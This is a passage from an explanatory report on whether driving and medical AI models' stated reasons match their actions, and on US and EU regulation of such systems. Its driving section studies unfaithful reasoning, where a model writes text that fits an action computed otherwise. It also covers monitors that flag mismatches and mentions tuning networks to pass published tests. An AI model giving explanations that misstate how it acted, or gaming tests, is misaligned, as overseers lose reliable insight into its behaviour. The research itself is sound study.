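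Correct answers to questions about a scene don't establish that a model drives for the reasons it gives. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects affected the car and what would happen if something changed. For example, a green light might be the reason the car drove on, while a car parked on the shoulder made no difference. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Across the models, the share of correct answers had no statistical relationship with the accuracy of their driving paths.

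### Training reasons and actions to agree

If a model's stated reasons and its path often disagree, developers can try to train them to agree. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. They compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The paths often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse, so better driving did not show that the explanations had improved.

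They then trained a separate model, called Pinocchio, to detect contradictions. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane. Pinocchio checks whether the description matches the image, whether the description supports the justification, and whether the justification supports the decision to change lanes. It also checks the planned path against both the decision and the justification. It judged individual links correctly about 87% of the time. The driving model's training then maximised

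−(path error) + Σ λ log c

where c is the probability Pinocchio gives that a link is consistent, and λ sets how much each link counts. A link with a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and one with a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3, so training strongly discourages clear contradictions. The table shows results for about 20,000 German driving scenes, none of which the model had trained on.

| Further training rewarded | Average path error | Consistent at every link |
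|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reasons that match expert reasons | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio scored 18 points higher on consistency than training for accurate paths alone, but its path error was about 4% higher. It scored only 4 points higher on consistency than training to match expert reasons. The evaluation may also slightly overstate Pinocchio's performance, because Google's Gemini model supplied its training labels and also judged the final results.

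Foutter and colleagues hoped that consistent reasoning would help most in rare situations. They inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes and checked whether the model's stated reason and planned path were both appropriate. Their model succeeded in 7.6% of cases, compared with about 4.5% for the others. That is a difference of about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance, though they describe it as 1.6 times the rate of Alpamayo 1.5.

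The researchers acknowledge that consistency doesn't prove faithfulness, because a model can learn to write text that fits a path it computes in some other way. Editing the newly trained model's text would help test whether this is happening. The two Alpamayo models give some reason for optimism. NVIDIA trained version 1.5 to make its actions agree with its reasons, and it responded much more than Alpamayo-R1 when Manalu and colleagues negated the decision. Nguyen and colleagues also found effects three to five times as large in the newer model. However, they report that it also had a stronger language model and more training data, so the agreement training may not explain the whole difference.

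### What developers can do with an unreliable reason

A stated reason that doesn't fully explain the driving may still help to find errors. Yu and colleagues propose treating a mismatch between the text and the path as a warning. Among the 100 cases with reliable reasons, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones (3%). This can work even if the text did not cause the path, as long as the text is a reasonable guide to what the car should do.

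They built an automatic monitor that compares the text with the path, taking the shape of the lane into account. The best version flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, while simpler safety monitors that ignored the text flagged at most 4. It also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths, so only 28% of its alarms were for unsafe paths, and if every alarm made the car brake, most of the braking would be unnecessary.

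Developers who review recorded drives can tolerate false alarms more easily, because each one takes only some of their time. At a more sensitive setting, every version of the monitor caught at least 88% of the mismatches, though more than half of the alarms were false. Speed also matters less in these reviews. Alpamayo makes a new plan ten times a second, but a version of the monitor that used a large language model took almost four seconds to check one.

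The monitor can't catch a dangerous path that matches its stated reason, and it depends on the reason being sound. In this study, people had already removed the unreliable reasons by hand. Eight of the 50 paths that came with those reasons were unsafe, so a monitor in a real car would have to handle such cases too. Yu and colleagues tested the monitor only on recorded plans and haven't shown that acting on its alarms would make driving safer.

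### Driving without language

*AutoE2E*, published in November 2026, argues for leaving language out of driving networks. It points out that a written reason makes a model easier to inspect only if someone has shown that the reason corresponds to the action, and developers mostly assume that it does. The paper's network produces one path for each set of inputs, and its developers say others can check their claims about it against the source code. The network has about 80 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for Alpamayo 1.5, and can plan up to 76 times a second on a consumer graphics card, but it cannot give written reasons or follow instructions in ordinary language.

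The accuracy of *AutoE2E*'s network suggests that a model can plan well on recorded scenes without writing reasons. Over three seconds, its average error was 0.74 metres, against 1.12 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.76 for Qwen-Drive-1.0, another model that uses language. Over five seconds, Qwen-Drive-1.0 did better, at 1.69 metres against 1.88. *AutoE2E*'s network had an advantage in the comparison, because its developers worked out its route from the lanes that the human driver took. They had also trained it further on recordings from the same region.

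A driving network without language output can't state a misleading reason, but it is still opaque. The source code shows which inputs enter and how the arithmetic works, but the learned numbers between the cameras and the planner are no easier to read. As with race in the X-ray networks, information can be present inside a network without controlling its output. A test output could reconstruct the route from the driving network's internal features almost perfectly, yet the planned path kept the car fully inside the route's corridor only about 40% of the time.

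Engineers would therefore still need methods such as feature patching and object removal to find out why the car took a particular path. The Autoware group also plans to add a separate reasoning model that runs once a second. Its developers could test whether the car's behaviour depends on the meaning of that model's output by comparing the effect of edits that change the meaning with the effect of a paraphrase.

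## What medical and transport regulators require

Makers could run many of the tests described so far before selling a hospital tool or a self-driving car, but the tests cost money and a bad result can delay a sale. Whether anyone runs them depends partly on regulators. US and EU regulators ask makers of medical models for evidence about data and performance, and for enough information for clinicians to use the output sensibly. Transport rules cover most driving and flight systems and focus on safe behaviour. Some of these requirements are legally binding, while others are only recommendations. The EU's main requirements for AI in medical devices don't begin until August 2028.

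### The US test of independent review

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, which puts it under the control of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2016, Congress exempted some of this software through the 21st Century Cures Act. The agency explains how it interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that it issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

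1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

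FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language the software's purpose, inputs and general method, the data behind it, and the results of validation studies. Clinicians should be able to tell whether the data represent their own patients, and whether the software's performance is untested or highly variable in some groups. The software should also point out missing or unexpected values for each patient. Makers can use other approaches that achieve the same end.

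A clinician doesn't necessarily have to be able to follow the model's calculation. The FDA's recommendations are the same for simple and complex software, and "AI/ML techniques" is one example of a general method that a maker might describe. But the FDA also thinks it helps clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to a particular patient, which is difficult with an opaque model. It is unclear whether a neural network with a good fact sheet would pass. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address.

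The pneumonia models used recorded features such as age and asthma, so they would probably meet the first two criteria. A maker could accurately describe the neural network's training data and report its AUC, but a clinician who read all of this would still not learn that the network treated asthma as protective. With the later transparent model, the clinician could see this immediately in the curves.

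Both models might fail the fourth criterion for a different reason. FDA does not accept software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its recommendations and people rely on automation more when they are rushed. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's cardiovascular risk from factors such as smoking and blood pressure, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. Deciding whether to admit someone with pneumonia falls in between, and Covington points out that the agency has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical.

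A network that analyzes X-rays fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how well its output is explained. The independent-review test therefore affects only whether tools that use records and similar information are exempt from regulation. Makers of image networks must meet the ordinary requirements for devices.

### What the FDA asks of AI devices

Most makers of AI devices get permission to sell, called clearance, by showing that a product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. Federal regulations set further conditions for some types of device. For example, software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue must be tested on enough cases from important groups to estimate its performance in each. These include groups defined by how the images were taken, which matters because scanner differences helped networks to recognise hospitals.

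This can take a lot of data. Suppose a network finds 90% of pneumonia cases and its maker wants to know that figure to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of positive images needed in each group is about

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138

Testing men and women separately on four types of scanner would take about 1,100 positive images, or 138 for each of the eight groups. At a hospital where 1.2% of X-rays show pneumonia, as in the NIH collection, a maker would have to check about 11,500 randomly selected X-rays to find 138 positive ones. The maker would naturally look for extra positive images elsewhere, but if they all came from one hospital, recognising that hospital would raise a network's test score.

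The FDA gives broader advice in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft published in January 2025. According to *AI as health care*, by another law firm, Hogan Lovells, the FDA wants makers to describe the model's architecture, validate it across representative populations, address bias early and monitor performance after sale. The FDA later put the final version on its "B-list", for guidance it plans to publish as resources permit. Final guidance would not be binding either, though a maker that ignored it might have to justify its approach when applying for clearance.

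FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a maker can get permission for planned changes in advance by specifying each change and how it will be tested. The agency first issued the document in final form in December 2024 and replaced it with the current version in August 2025. Such a plan would suit a maker that expects to retrain its network for a new scanner. Repairing an unforeseen shortcut might fall outside the plan and require a new application.

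### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. The strictest apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. The provisions below are the most relevant to bias and opacity.

| Article | Main duty | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Examine the training, validation and test data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination, and act to detect, prevent and reduce them | Provider |
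| 13 | Supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks, suitable input data and how to interpret the output, and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | Provider |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it | Provider |
| 86 | On request, explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision to the person affected | Deployer |

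Examining a dataset for bias under Article 10 of the EU AI Act could lead a provider to notice that every COVID-19 image came from one source. But the Act does not prescribe a specific test, and examiners find only what they look for or what the records show.

Comparing error rates by race also requires data on patients' race, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds Article 4a to the AI Act, which lets providers and deployers use such data to find and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. They must restrict access to the data, must not pass them on, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Deletion protects patients but could make it harder to repeat the test after an update. The article permits deployers, such as hospitals,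 to look for bias but doesn't require them to.

Article 13 does not require a saliency map or any other explanation of individual outputs. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues note in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) that the Act sets no specific level of explainability and relies on documentation to inform users. If a product can produce explanations, its instructions must describe that ability. A provider could therefore comply with an opaque network, as long as clinicians know what its output means and when to distrust it.

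Human oversight under Article 14 depends on people noticing errors and realising that they should override the system. The Michigan trial gives reason to doubt that they will, since clinicians accepted many of a biased model's predictions even when shown heatmaps that pointed to the fault.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, such as ordinary software for reading X-rays. European privacy law gives people some rights when a computer makes a significant decision about them without human involvement, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that they can ask how it used their data to reach the result. These rights would not normally apply if a radiologist reviews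 each X-ray. Abgrall and colleagues describe considerable debate over how far privacy law creates a right to an explanation.

### The postponed dates

Duties for high-risk AI were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, the European Parliament and Council have postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. ERTICO, a European transport partnership, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026.

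| Rule | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Binding | In force since December 2016 |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Recommendation | Final, January 2026 |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Recommendation | Draft published January 2025, final version planned |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Recommendation | Final since December 2024, current version August 2025 |
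| EU permission to use sensitive data to find bias | Binding conditions | In force since July 2026 |
| EU high-risk duties, Annex III uses | Binding | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| EU high-risk duties, medical devices | Binding | Start on 2 August 2028 |

The amending law doesn't change Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027, so people may struggle to use Article 86 before then.

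Many existing products may avoid the new duties for longer. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Under this exception, a provider that found that its network relied on a shortcut and redesigned it might have to meet the full requirements, while a competitor that left a similar fault alone would not. Other device and liability laws would still give the competitor reasons to fix the fault.

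### Why medical devices and vehicles follow different rules

Annex I of the AI Act divides regulated products into two lists. Section A contains medical devices, toys, lifts and other products that must meet broad safety requirements, often with a check by a private certification company called a notified body. The AI Act's duties apply directly to these products, in addition to the laws that already cover them. X-ray software that informs a diagnosis generally needs a notified body's approval, so it counts as high-risk under the Act.

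Section B covers products such as cars, aircraft, trains and ships. Public authorities already approve these products under detailed technical rules, many of them agreed internationally, and EU lawmakers did not want the Act to interfere with that system. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to Section B products. The most important ones require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for each sector. Car and aircraft makers do not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, but the European Parliament and Council expect the sectors to adopt corresponding ones eventually.

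ERTICO lists vehicle safety components among the products whose high-risk duties start in August 2028. This is misleading for cars, which are in Section B. ERTICO also expects mobility companies to use the new permission to process sensitive data when checking for bias. This may work for services such as traffic management, but the permission is not among the articles that apply to a car's safety-critical driving network. The network's developer would need another legal basis for collecting data on pedestrians' race. Age is less of a problem because privacy law does not class it as the most sensitive kind of data.

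Medical devices could still move to Section B. MedTech Europe, an industry association, reports in its *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* that during negotiations over the amending law, the Parliament wanted device law to absorb the AI requirements, but governments in the Council preferred to keep both sets of rules and prevailed. Notified bodies expect the substance to be similar either way. *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, from their association Team-NB, explains that a move would have transferred the requirements into the safety rules for devices.

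A separate proposal from December 2025 would make the move as part of a wider revision of device law. *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, warns that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would then apply only if the Commission explicitly added them to device rules. The Parliament's health committee has largely kept the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the Parliament would vote in December. The duties set for August 2028 could therefore change before they begin.

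### Explanations in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written more about explanations than any other transport regulator. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning gives guidance for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It distinguishes the explanations engineers and investigators need from those pilots and air traffic controllers need.

For engineers and investigators, an applicant should identify who needs an explanation, why they need it and which methods will provide it. The system should give a confidence level, monitor whether its inputs are within the conditions it was designed for, and record enough data to explain its behaviour after an accident. The Tempe investigators depended on such records.

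Pilots and controllers need explanations that are clear, relevant to the task and available at the right time. If a system recommends diverting to another airport an hour before landing, the crew could compare the weather and fuel figures behind the recommendation. During an emergency, a long explanation could distract them, so the designer might show only the recommendation and a warning about missing data, and leave the details for later.

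The concept paper is guidance, but in November 2025 EASA began consulting on more formal specifications. The amended AI Act also requires the Commission to consider the high-risk requirements when it adopts aviation rules for AI safety components. EASA goes further than the medical rules by asking designers to plan explanations for each audience. Designers would still have to test whether these explanations are faithful to the model, since a clear explanation can be wrong.

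### Automated vehicles

Rules for automated vehicles focus on what the vehicle does. The UN's Regulation 157, which many countries use to approve cars, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The system must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who is walking across the car's path at up to 5 km/h. It must also record events such as when it was switched on and when it asked the driver to take over. Testing the pedestrian requirement checks everything from the sensors to the brakes, including the tracking that failed in Tempe.

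The UN's vehicle forum has also drafted a regulation for automated driving more generally, built around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A manufacturer might argue that its car can handle pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, and support the claim with simulations, track tests and road data. Auditors would examine the argument and the company's safety management, and the manufacturer would report problems once the cars were on the road. The audit matters because no set of track tests can cover every situation, and a developer could tune a network to pass the published tests.

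The EU adopted similar rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, initially for vehicles made in small numbers. Makers have to document the system and its hazards, undergo an audit, pass tests and report on safety once the vehicles are in use. If a crash is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people's lives by personal characteristics such as age. This prohibits deliberate preferences, but a detector can miss children more often than adults even if nobody designed it to. To prevent this, a regulator would need to limit error rates for each group or test with children as well as adults.

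In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve a driving system before sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but do not include a test of whether software can drive competently. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. In 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems, and narrowed the order in 2025. Federal oversight therefore depends heavily on evidence from vehicles already on the road. Some states, including California, also require permits.

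### The evidence for two products

The table lists the main evidence that the makers of two systems would each have to produce. One is an opaque network that reads chest X-rays and moves suspected pneumonia to the front of the queue, and the other is an end-to-end network that drives a car without human supervision.

| | X-ray network | Driving network |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale, US | Comparison with an existing device, a description of the algorithm and test results | The maker's own certification of the vehicle, and permits in some states |
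| Before sale, EU | Clinical evaluation and a notified body's approval; from August 2028, also the data examination, risk management, instructions and oversight design that the AI Act requires | Hazard analysis, safety management audit, simulations, and track and road tests |
| After sale | Serious incidents and continued monitoring | Crash reports, and in the EU regular safety reports |
| Performance by group | Required in the US for this type of software; in the EU instructions where appropriate | No specific duty to report miss rates by age or skin tone |
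| Reason for an individual output | Not required | Not required |

Suppose the X-ray network depends on side markers. Testing by scanner type might expose this if the markers differed between scanners. But if all the test hospitals used similar markers, the network could meet every requirement in the table. Swapping markers between images confirmed the shortcut in the COVID-19 detectors, but neither set of medical rules specifically requires the maker to run this test.

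The driving network might write a reason for each manoeuvre, but its maker wouldn't have to show that the reason affected the car's path. If the maker cited these reasons to argue that the car was safe, a regulator reviewing the safety case could ask for evidence that they affected the path. If the maker relied only on the car's behaviour, that evidence would matter less to the approval, but investigators would still want reliable records after a crash.

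### Explanations or proof of good outcomes

These rules mostly require evidence of performance, and some researchers think that is the right priority. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and have also adopted treatments that had convincing theories behind them but proved useless or harmful. London concludes that careful evidence of accuracy and reliability should count for more than an explanation.

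In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods can't reliably explain a prediction for an individual patient. They also argue that clinicians tend to assume a network found whatever they would have looked for themselves in the area a heatmap highlights. They recommend thorough validation, including at other hospitals, and see explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors. The later Michigan trial supports their doubts about showing heatmaps to clinicians.

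Abgrall and colleagues cite the Hypotension Prediction Index, which is used in surgery to forecast dangerous falls in blood pressure from the shape of the pulse wave in an artery. It combines variables selected from millions of candidates, and its output has no simple physiological explanation. If such a tool reliably helps patients, withholding it until someone can explain it would also cause harm. They add that people don't hold doctors to the same standard, since decisions about who enters intensive care often involve intuition that doctors can't fully explain.

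The main reply is that validation can miss a shortcut nobody foresaw. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. One of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. The visit predicts death because staff or relatives already expect the patient to die, so the model would do well on held-back patients and at other hospitals with similar customs. If visiting practices changed, its predictions could become less accurate even if patients' health stayed the same. Someone who inspected the model's features could spot this risk beforehand.

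Evidence that a model performs well goes out of date sooner than evidence for a drug, and it may not apply even at a nearby hospital, which also weakens London's comparison between the two. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, and human bodies change slowly. A model's accuracy can depend on the scanner, the local patients and how staff record data, all of which can change within a year.

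Even a randomised trial can miss harm to a small group. Suppose 5% of the patients in a pneumonia trial have asthma, and following a model's advice doubles their death rate from 5% to 10% without affecting anyone else. The overall death rate would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point. The trial would need about 430 asthma patients in each arm, or roughly 17,000 patients in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm among them. About 20 additional people would die during the trial, and the researchers would find the harm only if they thought to analyse asthma patients separately. A doctor could have found the problem by reading one term of a transparent model, which supports Rudin's preference for such models where they are accurate enough.

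But this supports using models that people can read more than it supports requiring an explanation for every opaque model. The experiments with planted shortcuts showed that post hoc explanations can also miss a fault nobody suspects. If the law required these explanations, makers might add a heatmap to every product without making any product safer.

The case for validation also depends on whether anyone does it. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

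| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the studies were observational, with small and similar groups of patients and little analysis of subgroups. Lunde attributes the shortage of evidence to financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals, and a clearance process that lets makers rely on similarity to an existing device.

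The figure of 3 in 1,357 may be too low, because a search of registries and publications can miss studies that don't name the product. Makers also submit test results to the FDA, and some devices do modest jobs, such as measuring an organ on a scan, for which a trial of death rates would make little sense. Even so, trials showing that these devices help patients are so rare that regulators can't generally cite them to justify accepting opaque models, and most cleared devices have no explanation available either.

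Regulators could demand more evidence without requiring an explanation for every patient. For a model that influences who gets treatment, they could require a trial that measures patients' health. They could also ask makers to edit inputs, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers, and report how the output changes. Someone would still have to choose what to edit, though saliency maps can suggest candidates, as they did in that study.
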